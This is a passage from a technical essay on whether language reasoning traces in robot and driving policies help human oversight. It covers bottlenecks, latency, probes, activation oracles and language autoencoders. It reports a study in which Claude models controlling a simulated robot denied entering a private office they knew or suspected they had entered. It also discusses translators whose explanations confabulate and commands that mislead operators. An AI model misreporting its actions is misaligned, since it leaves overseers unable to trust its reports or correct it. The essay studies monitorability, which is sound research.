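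This defence can make robots less precise because their text often contains exact numbers and positions. If a paraphraser turns "3.7 cm forward" into "slightly forward", the gripper may miss the knob. If it copies the number, any other information encoded in the digits gets through too. Rounding to whole centimetres would shift each distance by up to half a centimetre. The arm that Zhang and colleagues trained to follow its numerical traces had an average position error of 0.171 cm, so rounding could lose most of that precision.

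Replacing even ordinary words is risky. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) worked with a real arm and a frozen VLA, meaning one whose parameters no longer change. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, they report that instructions with similar meanings can lead to very different behaviour, as Cui found with "stove" and "hot plate". Both results concern instructions given to a policy from outside, and a policy may be more or less sensitive to the wording of its own trace.

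Engineers can also prevent the executor from developing a private code with the writer by training it separately on language from people and then freezing it. Independent training protects a concept bottleneck in the same way. But words keep whatever effect they had when engineers froze the executor, which may already differ from their ordinary meaning. In *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), a command that mentioned a hammer made a real robot arm grasp a spoon. Spatial commands such as "move right" worked better.

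Bhatia and colleagues left the VLA frozen and trained a second system to choose its commands by trial and error. On tasks where the arm had almost never succeeded, its success rate rose to as much as 80% after 60 to 100 attempts. A system trained this way learns to choose commands that lead to success, even if they don't describe what the arm will do. If "grasp the hammer" made the arm pick up the spoon, the system could learn to use that command when a task required the spoon, and an operator who read it would expect the hammer to move. Their system has some protection against this because it can choose only from commands that a vision-language model has proposed after receiving the camera image and the task.

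## Costs in performance, speed and detail

Even if a robot's words steer its arm and keep their ordinary meaning, they may carry too little detail for the task or arrive too late. How much this matters depends on whether anything besides the words influences the arm's movements.

### How much a sentence can hold

In a strict bottleneck, the action comes from the message alone, so it can't contain more information about the scene than the message does. For an observation $O$, a message $Z$ and an action $A$,

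$$I(O;A) \le I(O;Z) \le H(Z) \le n \log_2 V$$

Here $I$ is the information two things share, $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the message before anyone reads it, $n$ is the message's length in tokens (the words and word fragments a language model writes), and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A message of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 therefore holds at most

$$20 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 20 \times 15.6 \approx 312 \text{ bits}$$

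A robot arm with seven joints, each taking 50 eight-bit commands a second, receives 7 × 50 × 8 = 2,800 bits a second, which is nine times what the message can hold.

The arm needs fewer bits than the raw figure, which is calculated as if each command were unrelated to the one before. Joints have mass and can't change position instantly, so successive commands are nearly the same. If a cubic curve describes each joint's path over one second, four numbers per joint are enough, and at 8 bits each, seven joints need 7 × 4 × 8 = 224 bits. The part that moves the arm can also rely on its training for much of the movement. It needs the message to locate the knob, but it may have learned how to turn one from thousands of demonstrations.

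Real sentences hold far less than 312 bits, though, because grammar and context make most words predictable. Each instruction in Hu and colleagues' strategy game carried about nine bits. *Alpamayo-R1* uses fixed lists of speed and steering decisions. Counting "none" as an option on each list, they allow 8 × 9 = 72 combinations, or about six bits, excluding any causes given in the trace.

Language can express an exact position but usually doesn't. Locating a knob to the nearest millimetre in a cube one metre wide takes three numbers of about 10 bits each, which would fit easily in a 20-token message. DeepThinkVLA's trace for the stove task only places the stove at the right-middle of the table. Zhang and colleagues' numerical traces were precise enough, but a person couldn't tell from them which object the arm was reaching for.

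Force and contact are harder to put in a message because they change after the robot has written it. If the gripper slips on the knob a tenth of a second later, the message can't include the slip. The message can instead contain a rule, like the ARCHITECT skill that lowers the gripper until the contact force reaches about 5 newtons. But to apply the rule, the arm needs a force reading that doesn't pass through the message, so the bottleneck is only partial.

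In a partial bottleneck, the camera and other sensors can give the arm whatever detail the sentence leaves out, but the reader still lacks it. *Thinking in Text and Images* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes text-only reasoning as capturing the causal order of steps but missing spatial constraints. An operator may learn from a text-only trace that the pan has to move before the knob turns, but not how close the gripper will pass to the pan's handle.

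Some researchers conclude that robots should reason in numbers. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* argues that language describes geometry and dynamics poorly, and replaces it with latent reasoning, in which the policy computes a few lists of numbers, never converted to text, before it generates movements. During training, a second copy of the network must also predict the right movements from those numbers, which discourages encodings that only one network can use.

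On LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with changed objects, layouts, wording and goals, this policy succeeded 64.0% of the time and π0.5 58.0%. The gains came where precise aiming matters. When objects had moved, the policy succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 26.8% for π0.5, and when the goal had changed, 37.1% compared with 24.8%. These results show that numerical reasoning can work well, but not that words would have done worse, because the comparison didn't include the same policy writing sentences.

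### How long the robot waits for its own text

A language model needs another pass through the network for each token it writes, so the delay grows with the length of the text. According to Stanford AI Lab, robots that reason in text usually follow a fixed template, listing at every step the location of each visible object, a plan, the position of the gripper and more. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (Bai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such robots may choose actions fewer than five times a second, or even about once a second.

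*TacitVLA* measured the delay with and without text on the same data-centre chip. On LIBERO, the model took 147 milliseconds to produce a set of movements without text and 495 with it. Each set lasts 250 milliseconds, so with text the model took almost twice as long to choose the movements as the arm took to make them. In driving, text increased the delay from 127 to 269 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in the extra 142 milliseconds.

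Success rates on LIBERO leave this cost out, because the simulated table stays still while the policy computes.

An obvious remedy is to cut the text short. Lei and Shan (2026), in *Think Less, Act Early*, tested this on LIBERO by holding a text-writing policy to roughly the time that their own model, AVA-VLA, needs for latent reasoning:

| Reasoning | Average delay | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 ms | 91.2% |
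| Text, cut short | 143 ms | 78.8% |
| Latent (AVA-VLA) | 144 ms | 98.3% |

Truncated text led to worse performance than no text. One likely reason is that the policy was trained to act only after complete traces, and a truncated trace may stop before the line with the next step. An operator would also have trouble with such a trace.

AVA-VLA updates a list of numbers up to five times before acting. A small network stops the updates early when more are unlikely to help, which led to an average of 2.3 updates. The result is stronger evidence that truncation does harm than that latent reasoning helps, because OpenVLA-OFT, the policy on which Lei and Shan built AVA-VLA, reached 96.8% on the same tasks without latent reasoning, only 1.5 points less than AVA-VLA. Lei and Shan's timings also vary between experiments. Five fixed updates took 312 milliseconds in one and 156 in another.

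Lei and Shan also report that AVA-VLA is six times faster than CoT-VLA, which takes 892 milliseconds. That comparison doesn't show how much time written reasoning adds, because Bai and colleagues classify CoT-VLA as a model that reasons by predicting images, without writing text.

Bai and colleagues' model, LaRA-VLA, first learns to write out its reasoning in words. Training then gradually replaces the words with latent states until no text remains, and finally teaches the network to produce movements from those states. This cuts the delay by up to 90% compared with policies that write out their reasoning. Lei and Shan acknowledge that latent reasoning loses the readability of natural language, and they hope to decode it into descriptions later.

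### Large gains from traces that another model writes

The arm doesn't have to wait for text if a separate model writes it while the arm moves. *ARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts two existing policies, π0.5 and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, to work this way. The second is an NVIDIA model that predicts future camera images along with its actions. The text comes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose vision-language model with 35 billion parameters, which receives the instruction and the current images and writes a paragraph of up to 900 characters.

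The paragraph covers the state of the scene, why it matters, the effect the robot should bring about, the next action, what to avoid and whether the task is complete. In one run on a physical arm, the writer updated the paragraph about once a second while the arm took 15 commands a second. The policy uses the latest paragraph that passed a check of its format and length, which adds only about 10 milliseconds to the control loop. The arm may therefore act on a description that is a second old, or older if the writer is slow.

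Puthumanaillam and colleagues first tried training π0.5 on two older kinds of text, Embodied Chain-of-Thought traces and short sub-task labels. The part of the network that produces movements gave this text little attention. The researchers suspect much of it repeated information already in the image and instruction. For the new format, they had AI models label about 75,000 recorded demonstrations with 1.2 million traces.

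Even then, π0.5 moved in much the same way when it received a trace that contradicted the demonstration. They therefore swapped about 5% of the training traces for contradictory ones and added a penalty:

$$L_{\text{cf}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; m - d(\hat a^-, a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the demonstrated movement, $\hat a^-$ is the policy's movement under the contradictory trace, $d$ is the average difference between them, and $m$ is a margin. The penalty is zero when $d$ is at least $m$. It trains the arm to move differently when the trace is different, but it doesn't measure whether the new movement matches the trace. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, whose language component is four times larger, already responded to conflicting traces, and the penalty produced no measurable improvement.

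RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, words each instruction in three ways. The policies had these success rates:

| Instruction | π0.5 | π0.5 with ARC | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 15.2% | 45.1% | 20.6% | 44.9% |
| Default | 28.0% | 45.3% | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| Specific | 28.1% | 45.0% | 39.7% | 51.2% |

The gains are largest for vague instructions, as expected if text helps most when the rest of the input doesn't fully specify the task. On a physical arm, the project page for *ARC* reports that π0.5's success rate rose from 9.5% to 91.7%. With 28 tasks run three times each, that is a rise from 8 to 77 successes in 84 runs. The tasks, such as putting the second-tallest object in a bowl or finding what is hidden behind a carton, were designed to require reasoning.

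The traces also saved some computation. π0.5 normally turns random numbers into movements in ten refinement steps. With ARC, it came within 0.4 percentage points of the original policy's success rate using a single step. This saving doesn't account for the computation used by the writer, which ran on a dedicated machine.

These comparisons are between a policy assisted by a 35-billion-parameter model and the policy alone. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used an external model to write the traces because the policies' own language components were less reliable at writing them than at using them. The results are therefore strong evidence that a capable model can guide a robot arm with ordinary sentences, but they don't establish that a policy benefits from traces it writes itself.

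The external writer is better for oversight than a design like Alpamayo's, in which the action expert receives the language model's internal numbers, because everything the larger model contributes has to pass through the paragraph as plain text. The bottleneck is only partial, though, because the policy also receives the camera images.

### When writing first makes a policy worse

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, got much less from written reasoning in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* They took one seven-billion-parameter network at three stages of its general training and trained each version for two driving tasks, with and without a written reasoning trace before the decision.

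One task was to choose a direction in an underground car park, for example to reach the exit. It was scored by F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that penalises both wrong decisions and missed ones. The other task was to plan a path to a target on an open road.

| General training before the task | F1, no trace | F1, trace first | Path error, no trace | Path error, trace first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only linking images to language | 63.73% | 68.89% | 2.23 m | 1.95 m |
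| Plus general driving knowledge | 70.40% | 69.13% | 1.75 m | 1.87 m |
| Plus traffic signs and markings | 73.49% | 72.14% | 1.82 m | 1.83 m |

The trace helped the weakest version on both tasks and slightly hurt the other two. Lin and colleagues explain this as compensation, in which text gives a weak network intermediate steps it couldn't work out internally but hinders a network that can already go from image to decision. Three versions of one network, tested on the company's own data, can't establish a general rule. ARC is a partial counterexample, since Cosmos3-Nano-Policy was the stronger of its two policies and still gained 12 points with default instructions.

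When Lin and colleagues retrained the strongest version on better traces, F1 rose to 73.85% and the path error fell to 1.74 metres, slightly better than with no trace. The better traces were about 42% shorter and included an average of 0.3 things irrelevant to the decision, down from 4.2. In their car-park example, the shorter trace leaves out the earlier remarks about the parked vehicles ahead and the absence of pedestrians. Removing such remarks may help the policy, but it also removes information an operator could use to check whether the car has registered a pedestrian.

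Lin and colleagues also gave the strongest version wrong traces. When every trace concluded that the car should turn right, whatever the image showed, navigation F1 fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they kept the model's own trace but swapped its direction words, such as "left" for "right", F1 fell to 16.80%. The second result doesn't rule out simple copying, contrary to their claim, because the swap changed the words that a copying model would copy, including those in the trace's final decision.

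Path planning degraded much less. The average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the fixed trace and 1.88 with the swapped words, though some of those traces contained no direction words to swap. A sentence can determine a choice between left and right, but it contains little of the information the car needs to place a path on the road.

### Learning from text without using it to act

A policy can train on text without writing text while it acts. Lin and colleagues tested this by putting the decision before the explanation, as Wulff and colleagues had done. Learning to write the explanation still changes the network. This version reached an F1 of 74.50%, higher than both the version that wrote the explanation first and the version that never learned from traces.

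Those versions also differed in training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of writing order. A fairer comparison uses a single network that Lin and colleagues trained on an even mix of both orders. On this task, it scored 74.04% when it decided first and 71.71% when it wrote first.

*TacitVLA* isolates the effect more cleanly. It compares three policies with the same design. The first learns without reasoning text. The second learns to write a trace and uses it when choosing its movements. The third, TacitVLA itself, learns from exactly the same examples as the second, but the part that produces movements can never read the current trace. The table sets its results beside those of Lin and colleagues:

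| Test | No reasoning text | Writes, then acts | Learns from text, acts without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (*TacitVLA*) | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Simulated driving score (*TacitVLA*) | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Car-park navigation F1 (Lin and colleagues) | 73.5% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| LIBERO-90 (Lin and colleagues) | 62.0% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

In all four tests, the last column is higher than the middle one or within a point of it. The comparison with no reasoning text is less reliable for LIBERO-90, because the 62.0% comes from an earlier project. Still, the consistent pattern suggests that most of the benefit on short tasks like these comes from training.

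The likely reason is that a policy's own trace contains no information beyond its inputs, so it can help only by adding computation. If the network has already learned to do that computation internally, writing it out adds little. ARC's traces come from a much larger model, so they can contain conclusions that the policy couldn't have reached alone.

Equal overall scores can hide differences that matter for safety. In the driving test, the policy that wrote first caused a collision in 5.5% of scenes, TacitVLA in 6.7% and the policy without reasoning in 6.9%. The policy that wrote first also drove 1.01 km per collision it caused or departure from the road, against 0.87 km for the other two. But TacitVLA had fewer collisions when those it didn't cause were included, 15.6% against 16.9%. These differences amount to a few scenes out of 441, so more testing is needed before anyone treats the two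 designs as equally safe.

Writing does help when the text stores something the camera no longer shows. In one simulated task, the arm had to press a button a given number of times. The policy without reasoning succeeded 7.7% of the time. The other two policies, which kept a written list of the steps they had taken, succeeded 73.3% and 74.3% of the time. TacitVLA wrote each entry while the arm was moving and used it for the next decision, so the list caused no delay. The list must account for much of the gain, because the number of presses so far was recorded nowhere else, although the policy without reasoning also lacked the training on text.

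### The incentive to drop the readable step

These results give developers a reason to train a robot on text but turn off text generation after training, if the robot does short tasks based on what is in view. On LIBERO, TacitVLA's success rate under altered conditions fell by 0.6 points, but it produced movements 3.4 times faster. Lin and colleagues' traces average 130 tokens for a three-token driving decision, and they calculate that stopping after the decision would cut the number of tokens by a factor of 44. The time saved would be proportionally smaller, since the network has to process the image either way.

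An engineer could remove the text for safety reasons, not just commercial ones. A car that reacts two metres sooner is safer in that respect, and a decision that doesn't depend on a text trace can't go wrong because of a bad one. But removing the text would also take away the operator's means of correction.

Both teams suggest ways to keep some text. Lin and colleagues would skip the explanation when speed matters and generate it for audits or operators. *TacitVLA* proposes writing the trace while the robot moves, to make safety-critical systems easier to interpret, but leaves this to future work. Either kind of text could alert an operator to a problem, but editing it wouldn't change the current movement.

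Developers have a performance reason to keep text that gives the policy information it otherwise lacks, such as a count of past button presses or a plan from a larger model. An operator who corrected the count could plausibly change what the arm does next. But when a hand comes near the burner, the camera already shows it, so a policy can learn to stop without writing anything. A developer who looks only at success rates and speed therefore has no reason to keep the sentence that mentions the hand.

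## Explaining hidden computation after the decision

A developer can take the sentence out of the robot's path to action and still give the operator something to read. The policy computes its action $a$ from a latent state $h$, and a separate translator turns the same state into a text $z$:

$$a \sim p(a \mid h), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid h)$$

The robot moves without waiting for the text, so translation reduces its performance little or not at all. But as with any text produced beside the action, neither editing $z$ nor a false translation changes what the arm does, so a developer who measures only how well the robot works won't notice a false translation. How far an operator can trust the text therefore depends on what the translator's training rewarded and on whether anyone can detect an invented detail.

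### From rationales to translated plans

Ehsan and colleagues called an early version of this approach rationale generation. As *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) describes it, people annotated an agent's states and actions with explanations, and a neural network was trained to produce explanations resembling theirs for the action the agent had just taken. People can't read the numbers behind an action, so the network could match their explanations perfectly and still be wrong about why the agent acted. If annotators usually wrote "I turned the knob because the pan was ready", that sentence would score well even if the pan had no effect on the robot arm's action. To detect the error, someone would have to remove the pan and check whether the arm still turned the knob.

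Barker and Leonetti's system, Somniloquy, translates an agent's predictions into natural language. It uses Dreamer, an algorithm that trains a network, called a world model, to predict how the agent's latent state will change after each action. The agent can simulate a plan in this model before carrying it out. Somniloquy takes up to 16 predicted states and describes the plan's actions and effects. This description is available before the agent moves, but the policy never receives it.

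The training data comes from a simulator, where a program with access to the true positions of objects narrates each recorded sequence. The translator learns to reproduce this narration from the latent states. This training rewards accurate descriptions of the world, which rationale generation did not, but it also rewards good guesses. If nine out of ten recorded kitchens had a pan on the burner, a translator that found nothing about a pan in the latent state would lower its error by mentioning one anyway. The translator also learns to mention only the kinds of things the narrator mentions.

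To check the translations, Barker and Leonetti had the agent carry out each plan, then compared the translation with the narrator's account of what happened. The two matched closely in Crafter, a survival game, and somewhat less consistently in a simulated kitchen. In a third environment, teleporters sent the agent to random places, so one plan could have several outcomes. There they translated 30 plans from the same starting point and compared how often each outcome appeared in the translations with its true probability. For example, if a teleporter led to each of two rooms half the time and 18 of the 30 translations named the first room, the estimate would be off by 10 percentage points. The frequencies matched the true probabilities only roughly.

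A mismatch can arise because the world model predicted the wrong future or because the translator misdescribed a correct prediction, and Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that their test can't tell these apart. If the robot at the stove wrongly reports that "the burner is clear", the translator might have accurately described a mistaken prediction, which makes the robot dangerous, or misdescribed a correct one, in which case only the display is faulty.

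### Probes for position and progress

A probe is a small network that engineers train to predict one known quantity from a policy's frozen latent states. Lei and Shan used three probes on AVA-VLA, their policy that reasons in numbers, and on two versions with parts removed:

| Version | Average error in gripper position | Accuracy on gripper state | Variation in sub-goal progress explained |
|---|---|---|---|
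| Without latent reasoning | 2.71 cm | 89.1% | 58% |
| Latent reasoning without reinforcement learning | 1.94 cm | 92.7% | 73% |
| Full AVA-VLA | 1.39 cm | 96.2% | 84% |

Here the probes are trained on the true value of the quantity they predict, and a reader can detect a wrong output by measuring that quantity another way. This check is easiest for the gripper, but the gripper probes are also the least informative. AVA-VLA receives the arm's joint positions and the gripper's state as inputs, so those two probes partly recover what the policy was given. The policy has to work out its progress towards a sub-goal, so the 84% result for progress is better evidence that the latent state keeps track of the task.

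A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the policy may not use it. A probe also detects only what its designers chose to look for, so probes for position, grip and progress would not reveal a dishcloth on the burner. Lei and Shan acknowledge that their probes don't fully explain any decision. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that a frozen probe becomes unreliable as further training changes how a model represents the same information, so a robot's probes need retesting after every update.

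A probe's output could look the same on a screen as an entry in a concept bottleneck. But if an operator changed "hand near the burner" from 0.10 to 1, the model's last stage would receive the new value only if the entry was part of the bottleneck.

### Turning a robot's latent reasoning into sentences

*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* cautions that better actions don't prove that a policy's latent reasoning is good, so an engineer may want to read the reasoning itself.

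*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man et al., 2026) replaces a policy's written reasoning trace of about 250 tokens with six lists of numbers. It trains this latent reasoning so that a small language model, the verbalizer, can turn the lists into sentences.

The training starts with a teacher model that writes five traces for each example. Each trace earns a reward for how good the resulting answer or planned movement is. The method keeps the trace with the highest reward, $\tau^+$, and the one with the lowest, $\tau^-$, and minimises

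$$L_{\text{verb}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(\tau^+ \mid h)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{p(\tau^- \mid h)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right]\right)\right]$$

where $h$ stands for the six lists, $p$ is the probability the verbalizer gives a trace when it receives them, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability without them, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the six lists make the better trace more probable and the worse one less so. No term checks whether each sentence is true. If the highest-scoring trace for a stove happened to include a false remark about the burner, training would push the numbers towards decoding into that remark.

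In one published example, a video shows a robot lifting a glass. The teacher's trace mentions a cluttered table and an arm avoiding nearby items. The verbalizer's shorter text covers the grip and the lift but omits the clutter. Huang and colleagues present the shorter text as more focused, but an operator who read it couldn't tell whether the clutter was missing from the policy's reasoning or only from the text.

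The text and the movement also have different sources. After the six lists, the policy computes five more, which encode a path through the camera image, and the part that moves the arm uses those five. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions, but say this doesn't affect the robot's actions. That is only partly reassuring for an operator, because the arm can complete task after task while the descriptions are false. To detect a false description, a reader would have to compare the text with the camera image or the planned path.

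Training the numbers to be readable did not make the model worse at reasoning about robot tasks. When Huang and colleagues removed the verbalizer's loss, the average score on three tests of this reasoning fell from 52.8 to 48.5. The tests scored answers and plans, so they don't show whether the training also improved the arm's movements.

### General methods for language models

Researchers have developed more general translators for language models. These translators work on activations, the numbers a network computes at a given layer. Most VLAs contain a language model, so the same methods could in principle apply to robots, but the experiments described here used only language models.

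*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, using examples that pair activations with written answers. The trained model's prompt contains an ordinary question and some placeholder words, and the method inserts the activations at the placeholders. An engineer could ask, "Is there a cloth on the burner?" *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes an earlier method that used questions whose answers were known from the model's input text.

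A fluent answer may still be a guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answers don't show how certain the oracle is, and that its developers found it often answered when its confidence was low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that a fine-tuned oracle can also have a blind spot for a particular concept, so it may fail to report a cloth that the activations represent. An engineer could estimate both kinds of error by asking about the cloth in many kitchens where the answer is known, but would have to do this for every question that matters.

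Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, don't need questions or answers. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$. A second, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then trains them together to reduce the error

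$$\mathbb{E}_h\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

The reconstructor depends entirely on the words, so they are a strict bottleneck for the reconstruction. The model under study bypasses this bottleneck and continues from its original activation.

The error measures whether the description as a whole identifies the activation, so it can be low even when some details are false. Suppose the text is "the arm is about to turn the knob for the third time", and the reconstructor doesn't use "third". Changing it to "first" would leave the error the same, so training doesn't favor the true number. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tests for this by flipping each specific claim and checking whether the reconstruction changes. Descriptions from one released autoencoder identified activations well above chance, but the test found support for only about 2% of their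 prominent specific claims. The rest may be true even though the reconstructor doesn't use them, but the quality of the reconstruction is not evidence that they are.

A description can also be too vague to tell a reader what they most need to know. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training compares each reconstruction with a single target activation rather than a set of candidates, so a description doesn't have to rule out other accounts of the same activation. For example, "The arm is about to use the stove" could score well without saying whether the arm will turn the knob or move the pan.

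*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as training continued, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. The usual method predicts a single activation from a description. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that would fit the description. If two descriptions fit sets of activations with the same average and spread but different shapes, Flow-NLA's reward can distinguish them, unlike the usual reward. On three families of language models, Flow-NLA kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

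*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tested what auditors could learn from such descriptions, including whether a hint had misled the model and whether it had silently fabricated something. A set of changes, including the use of activations from several layers and positions, together improved the results and reduced false claims. Every test result improved early in training, but some later got worse, so a developer can't use reconstruction error alone to decide when a translator is ready for an auditor.

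### Claude models in control of a simulated robot

When a general-purpose language model controls a robot, people can ask it what it did. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how five Claude models behaved in six everyday scenarios. The models faced each scenario both as a written hypothetical and while controlling a simulated robot.

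The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but they did much worse when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In another scenario, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to bring out failures, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures would happen in a home or workplace. The gap still shows that a model's good answers about a hypothetical robot are weak evidence of how it will behave, or what it will report, when it controls one.

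The study attributes the worse behaviour to models often failing to understand their surroundings. That can also make a report false, but such a report isn't a denial of something the model knew. Suppose a robot has entered a private office and its controller reports, "I did not go in":

| What the model had concluded | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| It was in a meeting room | The robot misperceived the room, and the report matches its mistake |
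| It might have been in the office | The report hides the doubt |
| It was in the office | The report contradicts what the model knew |

Footage from the corridor would prove the sentence false in all three cases but would not show which one had occurred. Better vision would help in the first case but would not stop the model from denying what it knew. The 62 runs include both the second and third cases.

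To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs evidence of what the model had concluded at the time. A translation of its activations could help because it doesn't rely on the model's own account. In a simulator, engineers could train a probe to predict the robot's true location from the activations, then check whether it finds "private office" at the point where the model wrote its denial. Finding it would count against simple misperception, though it wouldn't prove that the model had used the information. Failure to find it could also mean that the probe was poor.

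The same translation would be less useful for catching a perceptual mistake. If a robot mistook a knife for a spoon, an accurate readout would be "bring the toddler the spoon". An operator would find the error only by looking at the object.

### Why correcting the translation doesn't correct the robot

Translating a robot's internal states into language constrains the robot less than routing them through a language bottleneck does. Huang and colleagues' policy runs without its verbalizer, which developers can switch on when they want an explanation. Barker and Leonetti's translator works about equally well whether or not its training changes the agent's latent states.

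Developers can also let the translator's training reshape those states, with mixed results. The agent seemed to earn more reward this way in Barker and Leonetti's simulated kitchen, but its reward did not change significantly in Crafter. When *Train the Model, Not the Reader* trained a model to keep its hidden states close to their reconstructions, the states lost information that a probe could previously read, so a model can become easier to translate by holding less information.

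Explaining the computation afterward is less demanding, but the operator can't correct the robot by editing the explanation. Replacing "turn the knob" with "stop" changes the caption but not the action. Feeding the corrected text back in may not help either. In the experiments that led to Causal Self-Talk, the agent made little use of its decoded messages until training wiped its memory. The operator needs some other control, such as a new instruction or a stop button.

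A natural language autoencoder offers a possible way back from text to action, because its reconstructor turns words into activations. If an operator edited a description $z$ into $z'$, an engineer could shift the robot's latent state by the difference:

$$h' = h + R(z') - R(z)$$

But if the reconstructor ignores the edited claim, $R(z')$ equals $R(z)$ and the state doesn't change. Most such edits would probably do little with the autoencoder that showed support for only about 2% of its specific claims.

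Barker and Leonetti use language to change behaviour through training. A person writes a goal such as "go to the red key", and the agent practises inside its world model, earning a reward when the translation of its predicted states first contains those words. After 100 updates, agents trained this way in a small grid world reached all four tested goals every time. This method can change a robot's future behaviour, but it can't correct a movement already under way. The translator's mistakes can also affect what the robot learns. If the translator wrote "the burner is clear" for a burner with a cloth on it, an agent trained towards that sentence would earn its reward with the cloth still there.

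## Whether operators can act on what they read

An adult needs about 3.8 seconds to read a 15-word sentence, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 53 metres in that time. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average rate for silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Older people and people reading English as a second language are slower. A car would take about 4.9 seconds to speak the sentence at 183 words a minute, the average rate for reading aloud.

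These rates are for continuous text. An operator who knows the layout of a trace might go straight to the relevant line, but repeatedly looking up at the road will add time. In either case, a trace can come too late to use even if it is true, complete and controls the car's path.

### How quickly people take over a car

Research on automated driving gives the best evidence on how fast people respond. It measures takeover time, from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take far longer than the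 average, so a system designed around the average gives them too little time.

People respond more slowly when there is more to take in. In one of the reviewed experiments, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

Warnings in these experiments are short. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator test at Delft University of Technology in which a car drove at 100 km/h towards a collision on the road ahead. Seven seconds before reaching it, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!", which takes less than a second to read. If the display had instead shown a 15-word explanation, a driver who read all of it before starting an average takeover would have used 6.5 of the seven seconds. Most drivers would probably, and sensibly, look at the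 road first and leave the explanation unread.

*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites studies in which rapid takeovers were associated with poorer control of steering or speed. It also notes that long stretches of automated driving make people sleepier, especially on monotonous roads. Liang and colleagues report that outcomes get worse again when drivers are given more time than they need, so warning them much earlier isn't a full solution. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

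The form of a warning also matters. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* found that situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, was higher when cues came through two channels than through one. A tone and one word on a screen may therefore help a driver more than a well-written sentence.

### Approving, watching, assisting and reviewing

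Text helps operators most when they approve a plan in advance, because the robot can wait while they read. For a robot arm at a stove, reading a 50-word plan delays the start by about 13 seconds, which usually does no harm. Advance approval suits slow jobs and steps that are hard to undo, but it covers only the scene as it was when the robot wrote the plan. If somebody then puts a dishcloth on the burner, the robot needs to ask again, but it will do so only if it detects the change.

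Once the arm is moving, full sentences are mostly too slow. A single word such as "drawer" can still alert an operator to a wrong goal, and so can legible motion, which needs no reading. An operator watching several robots has even less time to read each one's text.

Remote assistance is easier, because a robot or car that can't continue stops and alerts a person elsewhere, who then has time to read a paragraph. When Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on a quiet simulated road, its traces mentioned animals that weren't there. A remote assistant who saw this text beside the camera image could have found the problem at once. But the assistant sees the scene only through the machine's sensors, so omissions in the text are harder to spot. The assistant also won't be alerted if the car doesn't detect its own mistake.

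An investigator reviewing an incident can spend days on a trace, so speed no longer matters. But the text has to be faithful, and the tests on DeepThinkVLA and the driving models give reason to doubt that it is.

### More explanation, more agreement

Even with enough time to read the text, people have to use it to reject bad decisions. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested something close to this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. For each mission, students had up to 24 or 30 seconds to choose one of two uncrewed vehicles. A computer called the Recommender suggested one of the two and was right 80% of the time.

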